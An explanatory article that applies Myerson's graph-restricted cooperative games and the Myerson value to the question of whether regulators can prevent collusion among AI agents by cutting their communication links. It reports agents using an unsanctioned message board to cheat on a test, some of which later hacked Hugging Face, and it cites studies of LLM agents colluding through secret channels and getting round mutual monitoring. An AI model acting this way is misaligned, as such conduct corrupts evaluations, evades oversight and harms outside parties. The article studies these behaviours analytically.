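# Myerson's graph-restricted cooperation and the prevention of collusion among AI agents

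## Coalitions, collusion and communication graphs: the basic terms

Cooperative game theory is the mathematical study of what groups of players can gain by acting together and how they might divide the gain. Its basic models let any group of players cooperate. In 1977 the economist Roger Myerson restricted this by letting players reach agreements only along the links of a communication graph, which shows who can talk to whom. AI systems now exchange messages too, and their operators and regulators can often decide which systems may do so. Myerson's model is therefore a natural tool for studying whether removing links would reduce harm.

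In a hypothetical example, twelve firms sell competing services in one city, and each deploys an AI agent, which is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal without a person directing each step. The agents set prices, place advertisements and buy supplies. Only some pairs of agents are linked, meaning that they can send each other messages. A regulator worries about what the agents might arrange among themselves, and its only power is to remove links.

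### The twelve agents as a graph

The communication graph has a point for each agent and a link for each pair that can exchange messages directly. Twelve agents have 66 possible links, and a graph with all 66 is called complete. If the agents form a line, each linked only to its neighbours, the graph is a path. If eleven agents are linked only to the twelfth, the hub, the graph is a star. Paths and stars are both trees, meaning connected graphs with no loops. A tree on twelve agents has 11 links, the fewest that can connect them. A graph's shape is called its topology.

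A component is a set of agents that can all reach one another along links, directly or through other members, and that have no links to agents outside the set. *Downsian Competition for the Myerson Value* (2026), which models bargaining between political parties, gives an example with four parties. The only links are between 1 and 2 and between 3 and 4, so the components are {1,2} and {3,4}.

How far each cut by the regulator divides the agents depends heavily on the topology. On the path, removing the link between agents 6 and 7 leaves two components of six. On the star, removing one link isolates one agent and leaves the other eleven connected. On the complete graph, a single cut separates no one, since the two agents can still reach each other through any of the other ten, and splitting the twelve into two halves takes 36 cuts. A graph can also be sparse, with few of its possible links,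 and still form a single component. The star has 11 of 66 possible links, and every agent can reach every other.

Real deployments form similar graphs. In many systems one agent, the orchestrator, hands out tasks to subagents and collects their results, so the graph is a star. A shared message board is in effect a complete graph, because any agent that can read and post can reach all the others, though shutting the board removes all those links at once. Direct messages between different firms' agents form a more irregular graph. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, describe agents on the open internet that serve their own users and negotiate through ad hoc channels with no common protocol. They contrast these with a planner, an executor and a reviewer that write code together. Those three have no objectives of their own, so the team is the smallest unit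 that acts independently. By that test, a firm's orchestrator and its subagents are one player among the twelve.

The actual links may also differ from the planned ones. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on a test, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators behind METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A regulator working from the intended design would have drawn few links or none. The agents that used the board formed one component, and some of them later hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

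### What a coalition is worth

A coalition is a set of agents that choose their actions jointly. Twelve agents can form 4,083 coalitions of two or more. The worth of a coalition S, written v(S), is the total payoff that its members can secure by acting together, and the empty coalition is worth zero. Describing each coalition's worth with a single number assumes that members can divide the total as they like, for instance through side payments. If outsiders' actions affect the members' payoffs, v(S) also depends on what outsiders are assumed to do. A common convention is to define v(S) as the most that S can guarantee itself whatever outsiders do.

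Most models assume that v is superadditive. In symbols, as in *Shapley-like values without symmetry* (2018),

$$v(S\cup T)\ \ge\ v(S)+v(T)\quad\text{whenever } S \text{ and } T \text{ have no member in common.}$$

Merging two coalitions is assumed never to lower their joint worth, because each could carry on as it did before. This is reasonable when coordinating places almost no burden on the members, but it can fail if the burden outweighs the benefit.

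Suppose that only agents 1, 2 and 3 can rig the bids for a city contract. Each gains nothing by trying alone. Agents 1 and 2 together can gain 80, agents 1 and 3 can gain 70, agents 2 and 3 can gain 60, and all three can gain 90. This game is superadditive, so the total gain is largest when all three collude. Whether they would stay together is a separate question. The usual test is the core, which is the set of divisions of the total payoff that no coalition can improve on by breaking away. A division that pays agent i the amount x<sub>i</sub> is in the core if the payments add up to v(N), where N is the set of all players, and every coalition S receives at least v(S).

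The core is empty here. To stay, the three pairs would need at least 80, 70 and 60, or 210 in total. Each agent belongs to two pairs, so the pairs' receipts always add up to twice 90, or 180. Some pair can therefore do better by leaving, whatever the split. This instability helps the regulator against the three-way ring, but a colluding pair may replace it.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, is a rule for dividing the total that always gives exactly one answer. With n players in all and s players in S, player i receives

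$$\varphi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

This is the average amount player i adds by joining the players already present, taken over every order in which the players could arrive. Agent 1 adds nothing when it arrives first (weight 1/3), 80 when only agent 2 is already present (weight 1/6), 70 when only agent 3 is already present (weight 1/6), and 90 − 60 = 30 when it arrives last (weight 1/3), so its share is 35. Agents 2 and 3 receive 30 and 25.

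Agents 1 and 2 would then have 65 between them, although they could make 80 on their own. The Shapley value is based on each agent's contributions and does not guarantee a stable division. Myerson's version applies the same formula to a modified game, in which a coalition's worth is the sum of its connected parts' worths.

### What counts as collusion

The terms introduced so far don't distinguish a price-fixing ring from a joint safety project. "Collusion" is supposed to mark the difference, but people disagree about what it means.

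Foxabbott and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed a definition that turns on who gains and who loses. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, restate it in full. It compares two joint policies, where a joint policy is a complete set of rules for how every agent acts. Write U<sup>k</sup>(π) for the total reward that agent k can expect under joint policy π, with later rewards discounted. Relative to a baseline π, another joint policy π′ is weakly collusive for a set of colluders against a set of victims if

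- there are at least two colluders and at least one victim, and no agent is both;
- U<sup>j</sup>(π′) > U<sup>j</sup>(π) for every colluder j;
- U<sup>i</sup>(π′) < U<sup>i</sup>(π) for every victim i.

It is strongly collusive if π and π′ are also both Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could gain by changing its own policy alone. Zeng and Rudzicz test only the weak form, since language-model agents need not play equilibria. In one of their experiments, four agents played a bluffing card game in which two of them shared a secret message channel. Compared with games without the channel, the pair's mean score per game rose from 10.33 to 31.80, while the mean score of the other two fell from 3.89 to 3.06. This is weak collusion even though the pair gained far more than the others lost, because only the direction of each change matters.

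Ordinary usage would add secrecy and intent. Foxabbott and colleagues left both out, as *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) explains, because the harm occurs with or without them and because they did not want to assume that artificial systems have intentions. The same paper still finds the definition too narrow. Language models may not have coherent utilities to compare, and the definition counts only players in the game as victims. In the message-board incident, no agent ended up worse off, but Hugging Face was harmed. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) avoids the second problem by placing the victim outside the game. It defines collusion as an outcome in which agents sustain payoffs above the Nash level while a third party's welfare falls below its own Nash level. To cover both kinds of victim, collusion can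 be defined as cooperation among agents that benefits them at the expense of people or agents outside the group.

A more basic objection is that collusion is only cooperation that someone dislikes. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) come close to conceding this in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, since they use "AI collusion" for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. The objection also applies to the utility-based definition. Suppose an AI agent tries to break into a data centre, and a monitoring agent and an auditing agent stop it together. If both score better for the catch and the intruder scores worse, then under that definition the two defenders have colluded against the intruder.

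This objection is right about the word, but the definition is still useful. Given a baseline, who gained and who lost is a matter of fact. The definition does not determine whose losses ought to count, so the regulator has to judge that for the twelve agents. This judgement also matters in practice, because cutting a link stops both the welcome and the unwelcome cooperation it carries.

### Which harms need a link?

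Hammond and colleagues class collusion as one of three ways in which multi-agent systems fail, along with miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate. They single out collusion for two main reasons. Agents that work together may be able to do things that none of them can do alone, including getting past safeguards. Several methods for keeping AI safe, such as having one system check another, also depend on the systems not cooperating.

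The most familiar evidence of algorithmic collusion comes from markets. After German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, according to a study that Hammond and colleagues describe. They see this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude, though margins alone cannot show how. *Mapping Human Anti-Collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports evidence that multi-agent AI systems can develop collusive strategies like those in human markets.

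Agents can also cause harm without colluding, which matters to someone whose only tool is cutting links. Suppose agent 1 could run a campaign of automated phone calls that earns its firm 100, brings agent 2's firm 30 in extra business, and costs the residents who answer the phone 150. The 30 is a spillover, a gain or loss that one agent's activity causes to other agents. The 150 is outside harm, a loss to people who are not players in the agents' game. The campaign destroys 20 more than it creates, so it is overgrowth, meaning activity beyond the level that would be best for everyone, residents included. Agent 1 will run the campaign whether or not it can talk to agent 2, so cutting the link between them would not prevent it.

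Suppose instead that the campaign would cost agent 1's firm 20. Agent 1 would not run it alone. But if the two agents can talk, agent 2 can offer 25 of the 30 it stands to gain. Each firm then gains 5, and the residents still lose 150. Removing the link stops this second campaign but not the first.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* uses a similar test to define collusion. Agents collude only if they have communicated, directly or through intermediaries, and in the strict version only if removing some communication would have stopped the harmful action. The paper drops the strict version in practice because events cannot always be rerun without the message.

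They also count watching another agent's past actions as communication, which a regulator cannot prevent by blocking messages. Tacit collusion works this way, with agents responding to one another's actions without exchanging messages. Hammond and colleagues note that agents' decisions can also line up because of a common cause, in which case there is no link to cut. The regulator with the twelve agents therefore has to work out which harms depend on a link that someone could remove.

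## Myerson's model of cooperation restricted by a graph

In *Graphs and Cooperation in Games* (1977, reprinted in a 2003 collection), Myerson combines an ordinary cooperative game v with a communication graph g to produce a second game and a rule for dividing the gains. Under the model's assumptions, the regulator with the twelve agents can work out exactly which links in the graph, if cut, would reduce what colluders can gain.

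To illustrate the construction, suppose that agents 1, 2 and 3 can rig the bids on a series of small contracts. One agent alone gains 0, any two together gain 6, and all three together gain 12.

### Splitting a coalition into its connected parts

Take a coalition S and keep only the links between its own members. Those links divide S into connected parts, which are its components when everyone outside S is ignored. Write S/g for the collection of these parts. The graph-restricted game gives S the sum of what its parts are worth:

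$$v^g(S)=\sum_{C\in S/g} v(C).$$

A connected coalition keeps its full worth. In a disconnected one, each part acts on its own.

Suppose the graph is the path 1-2-3, so agents 1 and 3 have no direct link. The coalitions {1,2} and {2,3} are still worth 6 each, and all three agents together are still worth 12, because agent 2 can carry messages between the other two. But {1,3} is now worth 0, because its members can reach each other only through agent 2, who is not in the coalition. It therefore splits into two single agents, each worth 0. Removing the link 2-3 as well reduces the worth of {2,3} to 0 and that of all three agents together to v({1,2}) + v({3}) = 6.

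Adding up the worths of a disconnected coalition's connected parts is a modelling choice. Tarkowski, Matejczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Monte Carlo Techniques for Approximating the Myerson Value*, mention the alternative of giving every disconnected coalition a worth of zero. That could suit a machine that stops when one component fails, but it fits collusion poorly because agents 1 and 2 can keep rigging bids after agent 3 loses contact.

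### Two axioms

An allocation rule assigns every agent a payoff x<sub>i</sub>(g) for every possible graph g. Myerson asked for a rule with two properties.

- Component efficiency: the members of each component C divide exactly v(C) among themselves.
- Fairness: the two ends of a link gain equally from it. If g − ij is the graph g without the link between i and j, then x<sub>i</sub>(g) − x<sub>i</sub>(g − ij) = x<sub>j</sub>(g) − x<sub>j</sub>(g − ij).

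"Fairness" here concerns only how the players treat each other. A bid-rigging ring can satisfy it perfectly while the city overpays for everything.

In the example, these two properties determine every payoff. With no links, each agent gets 0. If only agents 1 and 2 are linked, they divide 6 and must gain equally from the link, so they get 3 each and agent 3 gets 0.

On the path, removing the link 2-3 would leave agent 2 with 3 and agent 3 with 0, so agent 2 must get 3 more than agent 3. By the same argument for the link 1-2, agent 2 must also get 3 more than agent 1. The payoffs add up to 12, so agents 1, 2 and 3 get 3, 6 and 3. On the complete graph, removing any link leaves a path with the two agents it connected at the ends, where they get 3 each. All three agents must therefore get the same payoff on the complete graph, which is 4.

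| Links present | Worth of {1,2} | Worth of {2,3} | Worth of {1,3} | Worth of all three | Payoffs to 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2, 2-3, 1-3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 4, 4, 4 |
| 1-2, 2-3 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 3, 6, 3 |
| 1-2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3, 3, 0 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

As a check, adding the link 2-3 to the single link 1-2 raises agent 2's payoff from 3 to 6 and agent 3's from 0 to 3, so each gains 3.

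### Why only one rule works

Suppose that two different rules, x and y, both had the two properties. Among the graphs on which they disagree, pick one with as few links as possible and call it g. It has at least one link, because with no links every agent simply gets its own worth. Remove any link ij and the two rules agree again, so fairness gives

$$x_i(g)-x_j(g)=x_i(g-ij)-x_j(g-ij)=y_i(g-ij)-y_j(g-ij)=y_i(g)-y_j(g).$$

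The gap between the rules, x<sub>i</sub>(g) − y<sub>i</sub>(g), is therefore the same for the two agents joined by any link. Since links connect all the agents in a component, directly or through others, the gap is the same for all of them. Both rules give the component the same total, v(C), so the gap is zero and the rules agree on g.

This shows that there is at most one rule, though there might still be none. Huettner (2026), in *Balanced Contributions in Networks and Games with Externalities*, counts the equations for a closely related pair of axioms, and the count is the same here. In a component with c members, one equation fixes the total payoff, and the links of any tree that connects the members give c − 1 more. Together these determine all c payoffs. Every further link adds an equation that the payoffs must also satisfy. With twelve agents on the complete graph, 12 equations determine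 the payoffs, and the other 55 could in principle conflict with them.

None of them does, because the Shapley value of the graph-restricted game v<sup>g</sup>, called the Myerson value, satisfies them all. The Shapley value pays each agent the average amount it adds when it joins, over all orders of joining.

Component efficiency holds because each connected part of a coalition lies within a single component. The amount an agent adds when it arrives therefore depends only on which members of its own component are already present, so in every order of arrival the amounts added by the members of a component C sum to v(C).

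To prove fairness, let w = v<sup>g</sup> − v<sup>g−ij</sup> be the difference between the game with a link ij and the game without it. A coalition that lacks i or j cannot use the link, so w is zero for it. That makes i and j interchangeable in w, and the Shapley value gives interchangeable players equal payoffs. It is also additive, meaning that a player's payoff in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's payoffs in each. Players i and j therefore each gain their Shapley value in w from the link, and these gains are equal.

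On the path, for instance, the link 2-3 adds 6 to {2,3}, 6 to {1,2,3} and nothing to any other coalition. The later of agents 2 and 3 to arrive adds that 6. Each arrives later in half of the orders, so each gains 3 from the link. Agent 2's total payoff is 6, the average of the 0 it adds if it arrives first, the 6 if second and the 12 if last.

*Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules*, Myerson's 1980 extension of the model, helps explain why a colluding ring might divide its takings this way. It describes equal gains as a familiar common-sense notion and cites experiments that support it. It also shows that the rule has balanced contributions, meaning that if agent i withdrew from all its links, agent j would lose exactly as much as i would lose if j withdrew. No agent can then demand more by threatening to leave, since the other can make an equal threat. This is a reasonable account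 of bargaining between equals who can compare their gains, but it does not establish that AI agents bargain this way. The regulator's main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because the total that a component gains follows from component efficiency alone, and fairness determines only how that total is split.

### Neither end loses by having a link

The link between i and j changes their payoffs by the same amount, and Myerson proved that in a superadditive game this change is never a loss. For any coalition that contains both i and j, the link either joins two connected parts into one or changes nothing, and superadditivity means that joining parts cannot lower the coalition's worth. For any coalition without i, the link has no effect. So what i adds to each coalition it joins is at least as large with the link as without it, and so is the average of those amounts, which is i's payoff. The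 same argument applies to j.

Myerson calls a rule with this property stable. Stability in the core is different, because it concerns whole coalitions breaking away. His result covers only the two agents that the new link joins. Adding the link 1-3 to the path raises agents 1 and 3 from 3 to 4 each, while agent 2 drops from 6 to 4. The new link matters only in the third of orders where agent 2 arrives last. In those orders agents 1 and 3 have already made 6 together, so agent 2 adds 6 instead of 12.

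A regulator that cuts a link has to enforce the cut, because in a superadditive game both agents would be at least as well off restoring the link, and usually better off. The gain depends on the link, from 1 each for 1-3 on the complete graph to 3 each for 2-3 on the path. *On the Stability of Cooperation Structures* (Haeringer, 2002) shows that the complete graph is stable for a much larger class of games than the superadditive ones. Looking at one link at a time can still mislead, because two agents may do better without links to a third. *Endogenous Formation of Links Between Players and of Coalitions* (Aumann and Myerson, 2003) gives a superadditive game in which a pair makes 60 and all three players make 72, so two players on their own get 30 each but only 24 each once the third joins on equal terms.

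### Which cuts lower the total

If the regulator removes the link 1-3 from the complete graph, the three agents can still gain 12 together, and the city loses as much as before. Only the division of the gain changes. Agent 2, who now connects the other two, gets 6 instead of 4. The total gain falls to 6 if the regulator also removes 2-3, which cuts off agent 3, and to 0 if it removes the last link.

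This holds for any v. The total over all agents is the sum of v(C) over the components of the graph, so a cut that doesn't change the components doesn't change the total. Jackson (2001), in *The Stability and Efficiency of Economic and Social Networks*, likewise notes that worth in Myerson's model depends on which players are connected, not on how they are connected.

With twelve agents, the effect can be large. Let any group of s agents be worth 6(s − 1), which fits the three-agent example. On the complete graph, the twelve agents gain 66, or 5.5 each. If the regulator removes 55 of the 66 links and leaves a star, the total is still 66, so the city saves nothing. Each link of a tree adds 6 to every coalition that contains both its ends, and the Myerson value splits that 6 equally between them, so an agent on a tree gets 3 for each of its links. The hub, with 11 links, therefore gets 33,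 which is 27.5 more than before, and every other agent gets 3.

Once the graph is a tree, every further cut separates some agents from the others, but how much this reduces their total gain depends on v. In the game just described, each cut to a tree reduces the total by 6. Splitting a path of twelve agents in half leaves 60 out of 66, the same as detaching one agent from the end. Suppose instead that rigging works only with at least seven participants, and that any group of seven or more gains 66. Cutting the path in the middle then reduces the total to 0, while detaching the end agent leaves eleven agents who still gain the full 66. A regulator that knows the graph but not v cannot tell which of these two games the agents are playing.

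The broker can earn a share even if it cannot rig anything itself. *An efficient value for TU games with a cooperation structure* (Casajus, 2006) gives an example in which any two of three productive players can make 1 together, and a fourth player adds nothing to any coalition. Two of the productive players are linked only through the fourth, and the third is isolated. The Myerson value gives 1/3 each to the fourth player and the two players it links. Without the graph, the Shapley value would give the fourth player nothing. Among AI agents, a relay service that cannot place bids could be in this position.

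Brokers are also a weak point for the ring. If the regulator shuts down agent 2 on the path, the total falls from 12 to 0, whereas on the complete graph the other two would still make 6. Cutting link 1-3 leaves the total at 12 but doubles the damage from a later shutdown of agent 2. The Myerson value can help find such agents. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018), a review by Tarkowski and colleagues, covers its use as a measure of how central each member of a network is and cites work that applies related measures to covert networks.

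### What the model assumes

These conclusions rest on several assumptions, and most of them are doubtful for deployed AI agents.

- Agreements bind. Myerson's players meet to sign jointly binding agreements. No court would enforce a deal to rig bids, so real colluders need some other way to hold each other to it, such as punishing a defector in later rounds.
- Payoffs are transferable, as they must be for a single number to describe a coalition's worth. Myerson's 1980 paper drops this assumption and proves that every game still has exactly one fair rule, although that rule requires comparing how much different players gain.
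- Relaying is free along any path. A message that passes through ten intermediaries works as well as a direct one. Jackson describes a model without this assumption, in which a direct connection brings a benefit δ below 1, a connection at two steps brings δ², and so on. Leaving aside the cost of keeping up links, removing one link among three fully connected players then lowers their total from 6δ to 4δ + 2δ², even though all three stay connected.
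- Components do not affect each other. The worth v(C) depends only on who is in C, although two rival rings in one market would surely affect each other's profits; Huettner studies games that allow such effects.
- The graph is fixed. Agents do not respond to a cut by opening a new channel or by moving to where a channel is available.

The last assumption fails in *Downsian Competition for the Myerson Value*, where two political parties can talk only if their platforms are within a distance d of each other. With four parties, the only symmetric equilibrium has two pairs of parties exactly d apart, which is as far as they can be without losing contact. If d is reduced, they move closer together and keep the link.

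Myerson also assumes that everyone who can coordinate does so, which means the largest connected groups form. But if the twelve firms' agents were connected only through an honest intermediary that refused to pass on collusive messages, each agent would be isolated and unable to collude, even though the graph would still show a connected star.

Each link in the 1977 model joins two players. The 1980 paper replaces links with conferences, which can have any number of members, and extends fairness so that every member gains equally from a conference. Conferences describe a shared message board better than links do. If a board is the only channel for agents 1, 2 and 3, they get 4 each, as on the complete graph, but closing the board cuts the total from 12 to 0 in one step.

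Casajus distinguishes two readings of what a link is for. In Myerson's, agents need links to produce anything together. In the other, all the agents together produce the full total v(N) with or without links, and links determine only who bargains as a bloc over the proceeds. Under the second reading, a rule should always divide the whole of v(N). *A Characterization of Egalitarian and Proportional Sharing Principles* (2025) notes that the Myerson value is guaranteed to do so only when the graph is connected. The same paper describes a 2012 fix, the efficient egalitarian Myerson value, which divides the missing amount equally. With only the link 1-2 in place, it would turn 3, 3, 0 into 5, 5, 2.

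On that reading, cutting links never reduces the total, so the regulator's only tool is useless. Which reading is right depends on how the agents coordinate, and mathematics alone can't determine that. Myerson's reading fits if the agents must exchange figures before each auction to rig a bid, while the second is closer if each agent can infer its part from published results.

### Computing the Myerson value

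The arithmetic can be done by hand for three agents, but it becomes infeasible for many agents because the Shapley formula runs over every coalition. Twelve agents have 4,096 coalitions, counting the empty one, which a computer can handle easily. For 50 agents, *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) puts the number at more than 10<sup>15</sup> for a closely related calculation.

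The graph helps somewhat, since disconnected coalitions get their worth from connected ones. For a connected coalition C with c members, let B(C) be the set of agents outside C that have a link into it, and let b be their number. A formula that Tarkowski and colleagues take from earlier work then gives agent i's Myerson value as

$$x_i=\sum_{C\ni i}\frac{(c-1)!\,b!}{(c+b)!}\,v(C)\;-\sum_{C:\,i\in B(C)}\frac{c!\,(b-1)!}{(c+b)!}\,v(C),$$

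where both sums run over connected coalitions only. The first sum credits agent i with v(C) in the orders where its arrival completes C before any neighbour of C has appeared. The second subtracts v(C) in the orders where its arrival absorbs C into a larger group. For agent 1 on the path, {1,2} contributes 1, {1,2,3} contributes 4 and {2,3} takes away 2, which leaves 3, as before.

How much work this saves depends on the topology. A path of 50 agents has only 1,275 connected coalitions. A star of 50 agents has the same number of links, 49, but it has more than 500 trillion connected coalitions because the hub forms one with any selection of the other agents. Sparse graphs can therefore still be hard to compute with, including the hub-and-spoke designs common among AI agents.

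Sampling avoids the full count. To estimate agent i's value when there are n agents, pick a number between 0 and n − 1 at random, draw a random coalition of that size from the other agents, and record how much v<sup>g</sup> rises when i joins. Repeat this m times and take the average. Let r be the difference between the largest and smallest amounts that i can add. The estimate is off by ε or more with probability at most p if

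$$m\ \ge\ \frac{r^2\ln(2/p)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The formula gives 18,445 samples for an error below 1% of r with 95% probability. This number is the same for 50 agents or 5,000, because the formula does not include the number of agents. Twelve agents have only 4,096 coalitions, so going through all of them is quicker.

But the graph affects r. Tarkowski and colleagues give the example of five players in which a group of size s is worth s². Without a graph, a player adds between 1 and 9. If the graph is a star, the hub adds 21 when it joins the other four, because it turns four separate players worth 1 each into a group worth 25. The hub's range is then 20 instead of 8, so the same absolute accuracy takes about six times as many samples. They also tested a hybrid method, which computes exactly what a player adds when it arrives near the beginning or end of an order and samples the rest. On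 15-player graphs, it beat both plain sampling and a method that used only connected coalitions.

All of this assumes that v(C) is known. For AI agents, finding it may require running the system many times with only the agents in C. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much each agent in a team of language-model agents contributes to the team's success, and the Myerson value was among the methods they considered. They limited their teams to four to six agents to keep exact calculation feasible.

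One shortcut is to ask a language model how the team would have done without certain agents. Lu and colleagues compared these predictions with the results of actually removing the agents. On a planning task in Minecraft, the predictions were wrong in 30–52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the reduced team failed. A regulator that estimated v for a suspected ring this way could likewise overestimate what small groups of agents can do on their own.

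## When cutting links reduces overgrowth: a worked model

With Myerson's model, the regulator can work out how much any cut would reduce the colluders' gains. The regulator can't use it to tell whether the city would end up better off, because v counts only what the members of a coalition gain. This hardly matters for bid-rigging, since the ring's gain is roughly the city's loss. But when agents 1 and 2 made their deal over automated phone calls, their firms gained 10 between them while the residents lost 150, and v would include only the 10. v also leaves out any effects that components have on one another.

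### Worth that depends on how the others group themselves

Games in partition function form remove the second limitation. Thrall and Lucas introduced them in *N‐person games in partition function form* (1963). A partition π divides the players into non-overlapping coalitions, and a partition function gives each coalition S in π a worth V(S, π) that can depend on how the other players are grouped. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos explain in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (2026) that a single number v(S) is enough only if coalitions do not affect one another.

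*Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities* (Casajus, Funaki and Huettner, 2025) gives a market as an example. Four firms have the same cost c per unit, and the price is A minus their total output. Each cartel chooses the output that maximises its joint profit, and a firm on its own counts as a cartel of one. If there are m cartels, each earns (A − c)²/(m + 1)². With A − c = 60, this gives the following profits and prices.

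| Partition | Profit of each cartel | Total profit | Price above cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 144 | 576 | 12 |
| {1,2}, {3}, {4} | 225 | 675 | 15 |
| {1,2}, {3,4} | 400 | 800 | 20 |
| {1,2,3,4} | 900 | 900 | 30 |

Firms 1 and 2 together earn 225 if firms 3 and 4 compete and 400 if firms 3 and 4 collude, so no single value of v({1,2}) is correct.

The table also shows a case that violates Myerson's assumption of superadditivity. If firms 1 and 2 are the only ones to merge, their joint profit drops from 288 to 225, because firms 3 and 4 respond by expanding their output. Eyckmans and Finus (2009), in *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities*, point out that the usual defence of superadditivity, that merged coalitions can always carry on as before, works only if outsiders do not change what they do. Myerson's proof that neither end loses by having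 a link relies on superadditivity, so it fails here too, and these two firms would do better to ignore a link between them.

How colluders would divide their gains also becomes less certain. In an example from Huettner, agent 3 receives a dollar whenever agents 1 and 2 are linked, and nothing else has any worth. Suppose agent 1 is linked to both of the others. Removing the link 1-3 would change nothing, so the fairness principle leaves the whole dollar with agent 3. But agent 1 could eliminate the dollar by cutting all its links, so the principle of balanced contributions gives each agent a third. In Myerson's original setting, the two principles always give the same division. *Values of games in partition function form* (Myerson, 1977) extended the Shapley value to these games, and others have since proposed several rival extensions. The extension that Casajus and colleagues study begins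 by averaging a coalition's worth over the ways outsiders could group themselves, which gives the coalition of firms 1 and 2 a worth of 312.5.

More importantly for the regulator, cutting a link stops messages but not spillovers. *Provision of Public Goods on Networks* (2016) makes a related distinction. If coalitions can keep the benefits of their activity from outsiders, each can be studied in isolation. Otherwise, each has to take account of its effects on the others and theirs on it. Coalitions among the twelve firms would be unable to keep most spillovers from outsiders.

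### Twelve agents and one activity

The following model is an illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are not estimates. It includes both outside harm and effects between components.

Each of n agents chooses a level of activity x, such as how many thousand automated calls it makes each day. The activity earns the agent ax − x²/2, so each further unit earns less than the one before. Each unit also has a spillover s on each other agent and causes harm h to outsiders.

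An agent on its own keeps going until another unit would earn it nothing, which happens at x = a. In a component of k agents, the members maximise their joint payoff, so each also counts the spillover to its k − 1 fellow members:

$$x = a + s(k-1).$$

The level that is best for everyone counts the spillovers to all n − 1 other agents and also the outside harm:

$$x^* = a + s(n-1) - h.$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives the gap between what the agents do and what would be best:

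$$x - x^* = h - s(n-k).$$

A component ignores the outside harm, which makes its activity too high. It also ignores the spillover to the n − k agents outside it, which makes its activity too low if s is positive. Cutting links reduces k, which strengthens the second error and, up to a point, offsets the first.

One agent's activity x is worth x*·x − x²/2 to everyone together. This is highest at x = x*, so the loss per agent, compared with the best outcome, is (x − x*)²/2.

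The model belongs to a family of public-goods games that Abe and Funaki (2018) write as partition functions in *The Projective Core of Symmetric Games with Externalities*. A coalition's worth is what its members produce for themselves plus what spills over from every other coalition. For example, with n = 12, a = 10 and s = 1, a pair of agents is worth 321 if the other ten are isolated and 501 if they form one component.

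With these values, a component of k agents chooses x = 9 + k. The table shows the loss per agent for three levels of outside harm when the twelve agents form groups of equal size.

| Size of each group | Activity x | Loss if h = 4 (x* = 17) | Loss if h = 11 (x* = 10) | Loss if h = 20 (x* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 21 | 8 | 60.5 | 200 |
| 6 | 15 | 2 | 12.5 | 98 |
| 4 | 13 | 8 | 4.5 | 72 |
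| 3 | 12 | 12.5 | 2 | 60.5 |
| 2 | 11 | 18 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 1 | 10 | 24.5 | 0 | 40.5 |

With h = 11, the outside harm from a unit of activity equals its benefit to the other eleven agents. Isolated agents ignore both, so the two errors cancel and the agents choose the best level. The loss on the complete graph is 60.5. Dividing the agents into groups of three removes 97% of this loss, so the regulator could leave many useful links in place.

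With h = 4, isolating the agents is three times as bad as keeping the complete graph. Isolated agents do too little because most of the value of their activity goes to agents they cannot bargain with. Dividing the twelve agents into two groups of six loses only 2 per agent, less than under any other division. The regulator would have to know both h and s to find this division.

With h = 20, isolating the agents reduces the loss from 200 to 40.5, and no graph reduces it further. The remaining loss occurs even without coordination, because each agent earns enough from its own activity to run it at 10 when 1 would be best.

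All these results depend on which agents can reach each other, not on how many links there are. On a path of twelve agents, everyone chooses 21 and the loss is the same as on the complete graph. But the path is easier to divide, since halving it takes one cut instead of 36. With h = 11, cutting the path in the middle reduces the loss from 60.5 to 12.5, while cutting off an agent at the end reduces it only to 45.8.

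### Which splits help

The same algebra gives a test for any split. Suppose that a component of m agents has a gap g = h − s(n − m) between its activity and the best level, and that the regulator splits it into groups of p and q agents. The gap becomes g − sq for the first group and g − sp for the second. Adding up the losses before and after shows that the split reduces the total loss by

$$\frac{s\,p\,q}{2}\,(4g - s\,m).$$

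If s is positive, the split helps when g is more than sm/4 and does damage when g is less. For the complete graph of twelve agents with s = 1, any split into two helps if h is above 3 and does damage if h is below 3, whatever the sizes of the two parts. An even split makes the largest change, because it maximizes pq, so it is the best choice when splits help and the worst when they do damage. With h = 2, halving the group raises the loss from 2 to 8.

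In this model every agent affects every other equally. Real spillovers are uneven, and Elliott and Golub (2021), in *A Network Approach to Public Goods*, show how that affects a split. Their problem is the reverse of the regulator's, because their planner wants to divide a negotiation in two while preserving the group's efficient agreement on something beneficial, such as reducing pollution. They prove an upper limit on what the planner would have to pay the agents to stay with the agreement. The limit sums the benefits that cross the dividing line, counting only the benefit of a little more effort. Separating two groups that help each other a great deal can therefore cost little if a little more effort by one would hardly help the other.

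With no outside harm, the twelve agents together choose the best level, 21. If they were split into two groups of six, each group would choose 15. A subsidy of 6 per unit, or 1 for each agent in the other group, would bring them back to 21.

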